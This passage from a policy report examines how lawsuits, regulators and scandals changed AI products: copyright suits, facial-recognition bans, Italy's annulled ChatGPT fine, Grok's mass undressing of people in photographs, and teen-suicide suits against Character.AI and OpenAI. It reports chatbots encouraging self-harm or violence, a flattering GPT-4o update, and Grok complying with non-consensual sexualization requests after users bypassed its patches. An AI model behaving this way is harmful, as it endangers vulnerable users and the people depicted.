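The Times case could decide more than Bartz did. In August 2026 the court dismissed two of the newspaper's claims, for contributory infringement and trademark dilution. Direct copying, OpenAI's responsibility for others' infringement, and the removal of copyright information from articles are still at issue, according to Ryan and colleagues. The news publishers now suing OpenAI assert rights in 10.8 million works, Rijo reports. The US government has sided with OpenAI and Microsoft, telling the judge that training should not expose developers to broad liability, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*.

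According to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026), the publishers object in their brief to both training on articles and retrieval, in which a chatbot fetches web pages and uses them in its answer. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, told the court that training was likely fair but that reproducing fetched pages likely was not. If the judge agrees, OpenAI could comply by changing how ChatGPT looks things up, which is much easier than removing millions of articles from a trained model.

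The logs that Wang preserved, or similar ones, could have supplied the best evidence of copying, but OpenAI now uses chat logs in its own defense. Its expert found 24 verbatim outputs in 20 million chats, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). That rate, about one in 830,000, supports OpenAI's view that copying is rare. But in January 2024, less than two weeks after the Times sued, OpenAI described such copying as a bug it was working to eliminate, so legal pressure may partly explain the low rate.

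Getty Images, which licenses photographs, gained even less from its UK suit against Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty sued in January 2023. During the trial in June 2025, it dropped its claim about training because it could not show that any training took place in Britain, and its claim about the generator's output because Stability had blocked the prompts Getty complained of. In November 2025 the High Court rejected the remaining copyright claim, ruling that the model did not store copies of the photographs. Getty won only a narrow trademark point about early versions that reproduced its watermark. According to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*, Getty took the copyright question to the Court of Appeal in November 2026. It is also suing in California.

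Microsoft blocked prompts within days of the Taylor Swift deepfakes. Getty needed over two years of litigation to get a similar patch, and the court didn't order it.

### Licensing

Some developers have responded to copyright suits by paying other copyright owners before a court orders them to. Ryan and colleagues argue that litigation is driving these deals and that the Bartz settlement may set a baseline price. For news, the timing supports their argument less clearly than they suggest. OpenAI signed agreements with the Associated Press in July 2023 and with the German publisher Axel Springer that December, shortly before the Times sued. But by then several authors had sued OpenAI, and the Times was in difficult talks with it. Licenses also give OpenAI benefits it would want even without lawsuits, such as reliable access to new articles.

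The music lawsuits are the stronger case. Record labels sued the song generators Suno and Udio in June 2024. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, and Warner settled with Suno a month later. Udio stopped letting users download songs, and Suno promised to replace its existing models in 2026 with ones trained on licensed music. If Suno has kept that promise, the suit changed how it builds its models as well as what it pays. Three companies control most commercially recorded music, so they can withhold nearly everything a song generator needs. Book authors can't easily do the same, because hundreds of thousands of people and companies own the rights to books.

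Fear of legal action may also explain smaller product changes. Euronews' *Vittoria del copyright* reported in July 2026 that OpenAI had quietly stopped ChatGPT from imitating famous authors' styles on request. The headline calls this a copyright victory, but OpenAI may have had other reasons for the change. More such changes could follow in Europe. In a nonbinding opinion, an adviser to the EU's highest court has suggested that Google could be liable when its Gemini chatbot reproduces news articles, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*.

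### Bans on facial recognition

Clearview AI copied billions of photographs from websites and built a search engine that identifies people by their faces. Few people knew about the company until The New York Times exposed it in January 2020. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued Clearview in May under an Illinois law that requires companies to get consent before collecting biometric data such as a faceprint. That month, to avoid an injunction in a related case, Clearview told the court that it would cancel the accounts of private companies.

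The ACLU's settlement in May 2022 made that retreat permanent and nationwide, with some exceptions. Clearview also agreed not to sell to anyone in Illinois, including the police, for five years. This seriously restricted its business and went further than bad publicity alone had. But the settlement did not stop Clearview from copying images. Its database grew from about 3 billion images in 2020 to more than 30 billion, and police forces outside Illinois could still search them.

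Clearview could not afford to pay the people in a separate class action, so in March 2025 a judge approved a settlement that gave them a stake of about 23 percent in the company. This meant that people whose photos it had collected without consent would get more money if the company's value rose. European regulators also imposed fines, including €20 million in Italy, but Clearview had no office in the EU and generally refused to pay.

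Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to spot suspected shoplifters. The FTC found that the system produced thousands of false matches and that staff had searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match. In December 2023 the agency announced a five-year ban on the company's use of the technology for surveillance. Rite Aid also had to delete the images it had collected and any models or algorithms built from them. It would have to test the accuracy of any biometric system it used later, and stop using the system if it could not control the risks.

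This order has the most thorough terms of any described here, but Rite Aid had already switched the system off in July 2020, after Reuters sent it the findings of an investigation. Journalists therefore ended the practice, and the FTC's ban kept Rite Aid from resuming it. The company closed its last stores in October 2025, less than two years into the ban. The FTC's complaint named only Rite Aid, so the firms that supplied the software could keep selling it to other shops. The case still gave other retailers a public list of the precautions the FTC expects, and some may have adopted them.

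### The fine that Italy lost

The Garante continued investigating ChatGPT after the service returned. In January 2024 it formally accused OpenAI of violating the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. In November it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month publicity campaign in the Italian media. Reuters' *Italy fines OpenAI 15 million euros over privacy rules breach* reported that the fine was mainly for training on personal data without an adequate legal basis.

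OpenAI appealed. In March 2025 the Court of Rome suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount, and a year later it annulled the whole decision. An EU rule gives one national regulator the lead over a company that operates in several countries, usually the regulator where the company has its main European office. Ireland had recognized OpenAI's Dublin office in February 2024, three weeks after the Garante opened its formal proceeding, and the court held in Tribunale di Roma (2026) that the Garante should have passed the case to Ireland at that point. The court did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the law.

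*Establish, Then Escape?*, a legal analysis of the ruling, argues that the decision may leave no regulator able to punish what OpenAI did at launch. Italy has lost its power over that period, and Ireland may never have had any, because OpenAI had no Irish office when the alleged violations took place. A company could then open an office in one European country and avoid fines from all the others, even if their investigations had already begun. This rewards companies for opening a European office late, though the court's approach makes some sense, since several regulators punishing the same conduct could reach contradictory results.

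The ruling has not ended privacy fines on AI companies. In July 2026 the Garante fined Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, €158,000 for failings that included weak protection of minors (Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor, 2026). Another emergency block also remains possible, since under the judgment any national regulator may still take provisional measures when people's rights urgently need protection. Italy's four-week block, which carried no fine, has so far changed ChatGPT more than the three-year dispute over €15 million.

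### Did the payments change how developers build models?

Anthropic's settlement supports the argument that lawsuits have changed only the price of copying. The company raised $13 billion from investors in the same week that it filed its $1.5 billion settlement, and it kept its models. Alsup had already ruled that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use, so Anthropic could keep using such books without asking their authors. A developer that expects to earn billions from a model might reasonably decide to copy books without permission and settle any lawsuits later.

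The opposing argument is that $3,000 is a very high price for a book. A developer can buy most books for less than $50, so Anthropic paid at least sixty times what lawful copies would have cost. Ryan and colleagues see US courts moving toward a rule that protects training on lawfully acquired material and penalizes piracy. Companies can plan around such a rule, and it gives them an obvious reason to record where their data came from.

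The second argument is stronger on how developers obtain books, and the first is stronger on what they do with them. A developer that buys used books instead of downloading pirated ones may end up with nearly the same model, and authors get no royalty on used copies. This could change if courts accept a broader theory of harm. Two days after Alsup's decision, another judge in the same district ruled for Meta on training but suggested that such training would often be illegal because models can flood the market with competing works. If appeals courts adopt that view, buying a copy won't be enough, and developers will need licenses or different data. No federal appeals court had ruled on fair use in AI training by late August 2026.

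Changes brought about by legal action have lasted somewhat longer than those brought about by publicity. Microsoft loosened its cap on Bing conversations within six weeks, while Clearview is permanently barred from most private sales, and a court can enforce the ban. Legal action has less of an advantage in the substance of the changes. Stability's blocking of prompts was a patch, and Italy's conditions for ChatGPT mostly concerned notices, choices and access. The Irish interventions and the music settlements went further and affected the data that developers use for training.

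Hardly any of these cases addressed how developers test a model before release or decide whether it is safe to launch. Judges and regulators dealt with the violations in front of them, which concerned copyright, consent and personal data. After an update made GPT-4o flatter users, OpenAI promised to let testers' doubts block a launch. No court or regulator in these cases required as much of an AI developer on that point, but nobody outside OpenAI can enforce the promise.

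## What happened when scandal and regulators met over Grok's sexualized images?

In January 2026, users of the social network X were getting the chatbot Grok to undress women and children in photographs. Within two weeks, Elon Musk's AI company xAI, which made Grok and then owned X, faced a worldwide scandal and pressure from officials in at least seven jurisdictions. xAI responded with two patches, both of which people could avoid by using Grok's own website or app. By early December 2026, the EU had banned AI tools that make such images, but neither British nor European regulators had decided whether X had broken the law.

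### From the first requests to the second patch

Grok has its own account on X. A user could reply to someone's photograph and tell Grok to put the person in a bikini, and Grok would post the altered picture publicly. Musk announced the editing feature on December 24, 2025. It worked without the permission or knowledge of whoever had posted the original, according to Harrison Dupré's *Live Coverage*, a running log for the news site Futurism.

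On December 31, Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and interest rose sharply. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between that day and January 8, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days, according to the New York Times analysis *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026).

Most of the dates below come from Harrison Dupré's log. The European Commission's order to keep documents comes from Nolan (2026), *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*, and the two national blocks come from Kapoor (2026), *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*.

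| Date | Users and officials | Musk, X and xAI |
|---|---|---|
| December 20–22, 2025 | More users get Grok to make clothes transparent | |
| December 24 | | Musk announces the editing feature |
| December 28–31 | "Undressing" requests take off | Musk posts the bikini picture |
| January 2, 2026 | India gives X 72 hours to report on its countermeasures; French prosecutors promise to investigate | Musk responds with a laughing emoji |
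| January 3 | Malaysia's communications regulator announces an investigation | Musk says users who make illegal content will face consequences |
| January 5 | Ofcom, the British regulator, contacts X and sets a deadline of January 9; the European Commission calls the images illegal | |
| January 8 | The Commission orders X to keep all its documents about Grok | |
| January 9 | The British government calls X's new limit "insulting" | X limits Grok's image tools on X to paying users |
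| January 10–11 | Indonesia and then Malaysia block Grok | |
| January 12 | Ofcom opens a formal investigation | |
| January 14 | California's attorney general opens an investigation | X announces a block on editing real people into revealing clothing |
| January 15 | Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sues xAI over deepfakes of her | xAI countersues, alleging that she broke its terms of service |
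| January 26 | The Commission opens a formal proceeding | |

By January 3, Grok's account had posted that "we've identified lapses in safeguards" and that urgent fixes were under way (Fatimah, 2026, *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*). A chatbot's post is poor evidence of what its developer is doing, and X did not announce any limit for almost another week.

Counting from December 31, X took about nine days to make its first change and 14 days to make its second. Microsoft took at most five days to strengthen its filter after the Taylor Swift deepfakes, with far fewer officials involved. Pressure from several governments at once did not make X unusually fast, although X might have done less without it.

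### How many images did Grok make?

The published estimates differ partly because researchers counted different things. The first came from *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), in which the European nonprofit AI Forensics examined more than 20,000 of Grok's images and found people in "minimal attire", such as underwear or bikinis, in 53 percent of them. Google's Gemini model judged that 2 percent of the images showed someone who looked 18 or younger. That figure reflects apparent age, not whether the images were sexualized. The researchers reviewed that group by hand and found 30 images of young women or girls in minimal attire, according to AI Forensics' *Flash Report*.

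Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, monitored Grok's account for 24 hours on January 5 and 6. Nolan reported that Oh counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour, while the five other leading websites for sexualized deepfakes averaged 79.

The Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that studies online hate, both estimated totals. The Times got the number of posts from Tweet Binder, an analytics company, and ran 525,000 of the images through two AI models, one to find women and the other to judge whether an image was sexual. It then checked a selection by hand and concluded that at least 41 percent of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualized images of women. Oh's figures work out to fewer than 8,000 images of all kinds an hour and the Times's to about 20,000 on average, so Oh's count probably missed many posts or covered a quieter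 day.

CCDH drew a random sample of 20,000 images from December 29 to January 8 and classified 65 percent as sexualized, including images of men and children. Its definition covered anyone in underwear or swimwear. CCDH applied that share to a total of 4.6 million images and estimated that about 3 million were sexualized, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

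CCDH also estimated that Grok had made more than 23,000 sexualized images of children. The estimate is based on 101 images in the sample, and sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. Others have since repeated it with more certainty. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material, although the figure is an extrapolation and CCDH did not use the legal definition.

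CCDH is hardly a neutral observer of X, since Musk sued it in 2023 over its earlier research on the platform. A court dismissed the suit, and an appeal was pending in January. But the Times also found a figure in the millions in a separate analysis that used a narrower definition, so the scale is not in serious doubt. None of the estimates measured how many of the people shown had consented.

### What the patches missed

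After the first patch, Grok's account on X told users that they needed a paid subscription to make or edit images. The separate Grok app still made images without a subscription, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). Conger and colleagues found that the limit greatly reduced the number of images on X. It helped St. Clair less, who told Fortune that many of the accounts targeting her already belonged to verified users. Henry Ajder, a deepfakes expert, objected that the limit left the model itself unchanged, though payment details might help identify offenders afterwards.

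In the second patch, X stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in bikinis or similar clothing. This applied worldwide, even to subscribers. X also stopped people from generating new images of that kind through Grok on X, but only in countries where they were illegal.

Neither part covered Grok's website or app. According to Harrison Dupré, Wired, Bellingcat and The Verge reported the next day that both still made photorealistic nude images of real people, including in Britain. *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (Desmarais, 2026) reported AI Forensics' January 19 finding that people could still get around the restrictions through the website or through Grok Imagine, xAI's image and video generator. A day later, Grok refused a request from Desmarais's newsroom, so the safeguards worked at least some of the time.

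Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes a more systematic test. Nine reporters uploaded ordinary photographs of themselves and asked the chatbot to undress them or put them in provocative poses. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests between January 14 and 16, according to dev.ua. In 31 cases the reporters had warned that the person pictured was vulnerable, and in 17 they had said the image would be used to humiliate the person.

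Grok complied with 29 of 43 requests (67 percent) in a second round of tests, down from 82 percent, according to Particle.news' *New Tests Find Musk's Grok Still Generates Non‑Consensual Sexualized Images*. With so few requests, the drop could be due to chance. Systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused comparable requests, so xAI could probably have blocked most of them too.

The public account improved much more. Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reported that Reuters found the account no longer producing the same flood of images. By January 22, the Times found, the account was ignoring most requests for bikinis, although it still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. MediaNama, an Indian news site, had worse results. It saw the account undress women in users' photographs and found that the restrictions varied between paid accounts.

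The patches also applied only to new images. Twenty-nine of the 101 sexualized images of children in CCDH's sample were still public in X posts on January 15, according to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month*. Even after X removed a post, anyone with the direct link could still open the image, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

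xAI's staffing may help to explain why the safeguards were so weak. Internal documents reported by The Washington Post put Grok's safety team at two or three people for most of 2025, Vergnolle writes. Hiring more of them would have been a structural change, which X did not announce with either patch.

### Was it the outcry or the threats?

X faced the outcry without an official threat for only about two days, from December 31 until India and France intervened on January 2. In that time, X announced no change and Musk joked about the trend. But such a short period, over New Year, can't show that publicity alone would have failed.

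After that, the two kinds of pressure can't be separated by their timing. X restricted Grok to paying users around the day of Ofcom's deadline. It announced the second patch after two countries had blocked Grok, on the day California opened its investigation. X could have been reacting to any of these, or to the headlines about them.

The second patch suggests that the law mattered, because X applied part of it only where the images were illegal. X applied the other part worldwide, including in the United States, where Grok had kept operating with limited government intervention, according to Bloomberg Law's *Grok's Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026). X may have done so to protect its reputation, or because a single global rule was easier to run.

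X's decision to fix Grok's public account but not the website and app is just as hard to interpret. A company trying to end bad publicity would start with the account, because researchers could count the images Grok posted on X but not the ones people made in private. A company worried about Ofcom would also start there, because Britain's Online Safety Act mostly covers material that users share with each other or find through a search. Ofcom (2026) said on February 3 that it therefore could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service.

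The weeks after January 15 are a somewhat better test of publicity's effect. Journalists had reported that Grok's website and app could still be used to undress people in images, Ofcom had no power over private images made there, and Reuters could still generate them. This suggests that publicity had little effect on Grok once most of the images were no longer public. The test is imperfect because California was investigating xAI throughout, and Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, opened its own investigation of X and xAI on February 3.

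X may also have benefited from the scandal. On January 6 its head of product, Nikita Bier, announced the highest engagement in the company's history, without mentioning the images. By March, French prosecutors suspected that Musk had encouraged the controversy to inflate X's value, according to a Le Monde report that Vergnolle cites. If they are right, some of the outrage helped the company, and a threat to block the service would have worried it much more than further bad headlines.

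### The investigations eleven months later

Ofcom moved quickly at first, giving X four days to explain itself and opening a formal investigation three days after that deadline (Ofcom, 2026). It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can also ask a court to make internet providers block a site. Its researchers planned to test X and Grok in February and March using Ofcom-controlled accounts and devices, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok*.

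Ofcom was still gathering evidence in the autumn. Its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), updated on October 14, reports that the regulator had not yet established reasonable grounds to believe that X broke the law, so it had not issued a provisional notice. Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, including intimate images and child abuse material, and promised another update before the end of the year.

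Ofcom dropped its assessment of X's duties to children for the time being, without making a finding, because X had fixed a fault in its age gate as soon as Ofcom raised it. Under certain conditions, the fault let accounts that had not proved their user's age see pornography. It had little to do with the reports about Grok that started the case. Ofcom found it by examining evidence it had collected, and got it fixed without a scandal or a fine. That is encouraging for other failures that the public can't easily see, although Ofcom was only looking because of the scandal over Grok.

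The European Commission's case goes further into how X releases products. According to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), officials are examining whether X properly assessed the risks of adding Grok to its platform and whether it sent them a special risk report before introducing features that could critically change those risks. Such a report could have warned the Commission about the editing tool before anyone used it.

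Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, and that one classified the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X had to include Grok because it is either part of X's service or closely enough related to it. If so, the law already required X to look for the danger of sexualized images from Grok. But X decided which products its reports would cover, and the Commission opened its case only after the images had spread.

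The Commission had not reached a decision by December 3, 2026. In late 2025, after a two-year investigation, it issued its first fine under the Digital Services Act, €120 million against X, partly over its blue check marks (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). At the same pace, the Grok case would last until early 2028. X is asking a court to annul the earlier fine, and the US government supports its challenge.

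California and the French prosecutors have apparently not announced an outcome either, and no court appears to have decided St. Clair's suit on its merits. Vergnolle reports that plaintiffs in other US litigation accuse xAI of training Grok on child sexual abuse material and of leaving out "industry-standard guardrails". Discovery in that litigation could bring out documents about xAI's training data and safety decisions.

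### New rules in Britain and the EU

British law already made it a crime to share, or threaten to share, an intimate image of someone without their consent, including one made with AI. From February 6, 2026, it also became a crime to create such an image or ask for one. Parliament had created this offense in 2025, before the scandal, so the outcry can at most have brought it into force sooner. People who make these images privately on Grok's website can be punished under it, although Ofcom could not reach them, but it does not require xAI to change the tool. In September Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures to stop illegal intimate images and deepfakes from spreading on their platforms.

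The EU went further and placed a duty on developers. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, that did not include a ban on tools that undress people in images. After the scandal, national governments and the European Parliament each added a ban to their version in March 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Campaigners were already concerned about such apps, but the order of the drafts is strong evidence that the Grok scandal helped produce the ban.

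The ban covers AI systems intended to make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. It also covers systems that a developer puts on the EU market without reasonable measures to prevent such images (Law Society of Ireland, *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps*, 2026). Suitable safeguards include safe prompt design and abuse detection (Kitson, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, 2026). The ban applies even if nobody posts the images, whereas the US Take It Down Act requires their removal from platforms.

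The same EU regulation gave companies up to 16 more months to meet the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, according to ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act’s clock and bans nudification tools*. These include credit-scoring systems, in which discrimination is much harder for outsiders to notice than a fake nude on X. Lawmakers therefore added a rule against a danger that had caused a scandal and postponed rules for several that had not.

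The EU ban on sexualized AI deepfake apps took effect on December 2, 2026, about 11 months after the scandal. That day, the Commission asked Apple, Google and Meta how they were keeping such apps off their platforms, according to Benton's *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect* (2026). NewsIreland.EU reported in *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) that nine of the ten most popular "nudification" websites were still accessible in the EU the next day.

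## Can a lawsuit itself be the public scandal?

A lawsuit can prompt changes to a product on the day it is filed, years before any verdict. The parents of two teenagers who died by suicide sued the developers of the chatbots their children had been using, and each company announced new safeguards the day it was sued. Neither case has reached trial. Most people first learned of the deaths from the lawsuits, so each filing was a viral incident as well as the start of a legal case.

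| | Garcia v. Character Technologies | Raine v. OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Death | February 2024 | April 2025 |
| Filing | October 22, 2024 | August 26, 2025 |
| First announcement of changes | Same day | Same day |
| Best-known later change | Ban on open-ended chats for minors, announced after 12 months | Parental controls, launched after 34 days |
| Position in December 2026 | Settlement in principle since January, terms undisclosed | Pending, as one of 33 coordinated suits |

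A complaint gives reporters a named victim, a named product and a detailed story. It is usually public from the start, and US law generally protects both the family making the allegations and a newspaper that reports them fairly from defamation claims. The parents in these cases also had their sons' conversations with the chatbots, so they could quote them without waiting for discovery. Someone harmed by a hidden risk would seldom have similar records to show a reporter.

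### Character.AI's year of changes

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died after months of conversations, some of them sexualized, with a Character.AI chatbot that imitated a *Game of Thrones* character. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google.

Character.AI announced that day that it would make sexual or suggestive content less likely for users under 18, remind all users that the chatbot was not a real person, and notify them after an hour of chatting. It had recently added a pop-up that referred users to a crisis line if they mentioned self-harm. The New York Times published a long article about Setzer at about the same time, so the company probably had some warning.

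In December 2024, two Texas families sued Character.AI. One said a chatbot had told a 17-year-old that killing his parents could be a reasonable response to limits on his screen time. Within days, the company announced a separate model for teenagers and tools for parents, and the Texas attorney general opened an investigation.

The Garcia case survived its first legal challenge in May 2025. The defendants had argued that the First Amendment barred the claims, but Judge Anne Conway let most of them proceed and declined, at that early stage, to treat the chatbot's words as speech (Calvert, 2026, *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*). The ruling made a trial and large damages much more likely.

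The largest change came on October 29, 2025. Character.AI said it would end "open-ended" chats for users under 18 by November 25, limit them to two hours a day until then, and introduce a new system for checking ages, according to Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*. The company was withdrawing its main feature from a whole age group, which was much more than a patch. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families, called it a "good first step" but objected that adults would still have the features that make people emotionally dependent on the chatbots.

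Character.AI attributed the ban partly to questions from regulators, and the timing supports that. In the previous seven weeks, the FTC had demanded information from seven chatbot companies and California had passed a law on companion chatbots. The day before the ban, two US senators had proposed barring minors from AI companions. Journalists were also reporting on the service that month, including on a chatbot modeled on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein that kept flirting with a reporter who said she was a child. Character.AI responded to that investigation with a patch, removing several of the chatbots the reporting had identified.

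The company's explanation leaves out the lawsuits' role in attracting regulators' interest. Garcia had testified to a Senate subcommittee in September, and Tech Justice Law (2026), the group Jain runs, credits its suits against Character.AI with raising public awareness. A defendant also has a reason to credit regulators, since saying a plaintiff forced the change would sound like an admission. The lawsuits probably led to the first patches directly, through publicity, and to the ban more indirectly, by bringing in officials and raising expected damages.

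### OpenAI's announcements after Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died in April 2025. His parents allege that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts and drew him away from his family. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that they also allege OpenAI had technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm. If that is true, OpenAI had been guarding against the copyright lawsuits it already faced.

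On the day the parents sued, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), which acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. ChatGPT might refer someone to a crisis line at first and then, many messages later, give an answer that broke its own rules. A parent or journalist who tested the chatbot with one question would have seen only the good answer. OpenAI wrote that it had "learned over time" about this weakness, so the lawsuit seems to have prompted it to publicize a danger that it already knew about and that outsiders could easily miss.

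The company also promised parental controls. A week later, OpenAI said in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that they would arrive within a month, and they did. According to its *Introducing parental controls* (2025), parents could link their account to a teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT was unavailable and turn off features such as memory. If the system detected signs of self-harm, trained staff would review them and alert the parents in serious cases. But the controls worked only if the teenager agreed to the link, and the teenager could undo it later, although the parents would be told.

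OpenAI says it had begun this work earlier in the year and had planned to say more after its next major update, but "recent heartbreaking cases" persuaded it to speak sooner. That is believable, because 34 days is a short time to design and staff a system for alerting parents. The lawsuit therefore explains the timing of the controls better than their existence.

Officials were also pressing the company. The letter from 44 attorneys general about chatbots and children, which followed the scandal over Meta's guidelines, was dated the day before the Raines sued. OpenAI consulted the attorneys general of California and Delaware about the controls. Both had unusual influence at the time because they were reviewing its plan to restructure as a business.

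Fear of losing the Raine case is a less convincing explanation for how quickly OpenAI acted. Many US courts don't let plaintiffs use a later safety improvement to prove a product was defective, but California courts generally allow it in strict liability claims, and the Raines had brought such claims. OpenAI's lawyers could therefore have seen some risk in changing ChatGPT so soon. The company went ahead anyway, which suggests it was more worried about the public or officials than about the trial.

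Some later changes went beyond parental settings to the model itself. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) described a new version of the default model, developed with more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI reported that responses falling short of its standards had dropped by 65 to 80 percent. The company set those standards and measured the results itself, so the figures are weak evidence of how many people the update protected.

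Adults waited longer than teenagers for new protections. OpenAI first suggested in August 2025 that ChatGPT might contact someone a user had chosen if that user was in crisis, and it began releasing the feature in May 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). The delay may reflect public attention, which had been mostly on teenagers, or the feature may have been harder to build. That focus on teenagers did not match the lawsuits well. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) relays a summary of eight suits from the plaintiffs' motion to have a single court handle them. Five involved deaths, and three of the five people who died were adults, aged 23, 26 and 48, whom parental controls could not have helped.

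### Dozens more suits

In November 2025, OpenAI denied responsibility for Raine's death. It told the court that his chat history showed years of earlier suicidal thoughts and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025).

On January 30, 2026, a San Francisco judge grouped Raine with similar cases. *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (Daily Journal, 2026) counted 13 of them, while *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (MLex, 2026) counted 12 and reported that the judge had paused them until a trial judge took over. *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reported about two dozen cases by late July and said plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more. The latest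 count, published on December 1 in *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (The San Francisco Focal, 2026), is 33. It includes only the coordinated California cases, so the national total is higher.

At least 12 states have also sued OpenAI. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight others filed separate but coordinated suits on October 14 (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Texas sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, later that month (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*). California and Oregon followed in November. The states mostly argue that OpenAI deceived consumers by calling ChatGPT safe, a claim that does not require them to prove what caused any particular death.

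Earlier publicity seems to have encouraged some of these cases. Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, said that incidents across the country led to the state's suit, rather than any specific incident in Oregon, according to OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026). Oregon wants stronger safeguards and at least $2.035 billion. It alleges that teenagers can easily bypass the protections in ChatGPT for Teens, a recent version that it says did not alert parents when users asked about suicide or eating disorders. If Oregon is right, OpenAI had not solved the problem its 2025 controls were meant to address.

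OpenAI reacted less dramatically to the October suits than it had to Raine. A spokesperson promised more safeguards, but the examples given were parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users, which all already existed. By then a suit against OpenAI was familiar news. A complaint probably works best as a scandal when it reveals a new kind of harm, and families who sue later may have to rely more on the court.

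### From Garcia's complaint to SB 243

Garcia's suit also helped bring about a law before it was settled. State senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 243, California's bill on companion chatbots, in January 2025, three months after Garcia sued. Padilla cited Setzer's death in arguing for it, and Garcia campaigned alongside him. The Raine suit was filed about two weeks before the legislature's final vote. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on October 13, 2025, less than a year after Garcia sued.

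SB 243 requires the operator of a companion chatbot to have a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, including referring users to crisis services. If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must tell the user that the chatbot is artificial, remind them every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit images. These duties closely follow Garcia's complaints about Character.AI. This similarity and Padilla's statements are strong evidence that the lawsuit influenced the law, though the state might eventually have regulated companion chatbots anyway.

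The law, in force since January 2026, also makes later lawsuits easier. Someone injured by a violation can seek a court order against the operator, as well as either their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is larger.

The final version was weaker than earlier drafts. Lawmakers dropped a requirement to report how often chatbots themselves brought up suicide. From July 2027, operators will instead report how often they referred users to crisis services, so the state will learn how often a safeguard worked but not how often it failed. Newsom also vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept children from using many companion chatbots.

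### Shapira's theory and the verdicts against Meta

The legal scholar Roy Shapira explains these effects in general terms in *Law and Reputation* (2020). People who hear about a harm often can't tell whether the company was unlucky or knew about the danger and ignored it. The difference matters because a company that ignored one danger may well ignore others. Shapira argues that litigation produces information that helps people decide, and that this information can damage a company even if it never loses in court.

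A lawsuit releases information in stages. The complaint sets out one side's story in detail. A judge who refuses to dismiss the case signals that the claims deserve a hearing. Discovery and testimony can then show what managers knew and when, and what they did. Journalists report this to customers, investors and officials, who revise their opinion of the company. They may also come to think better of it, because the same process can clear a defendant. OpenAI's statement about its 100 or more referrals is an attempt to clear itself.

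In Garcia and Raine, most of the changes came after the first stage, before the public had seen much internal evidence. Two verdicts against Meta in March 2026 are a better test of the later stages, although they concerned social media, not AI chatbots.

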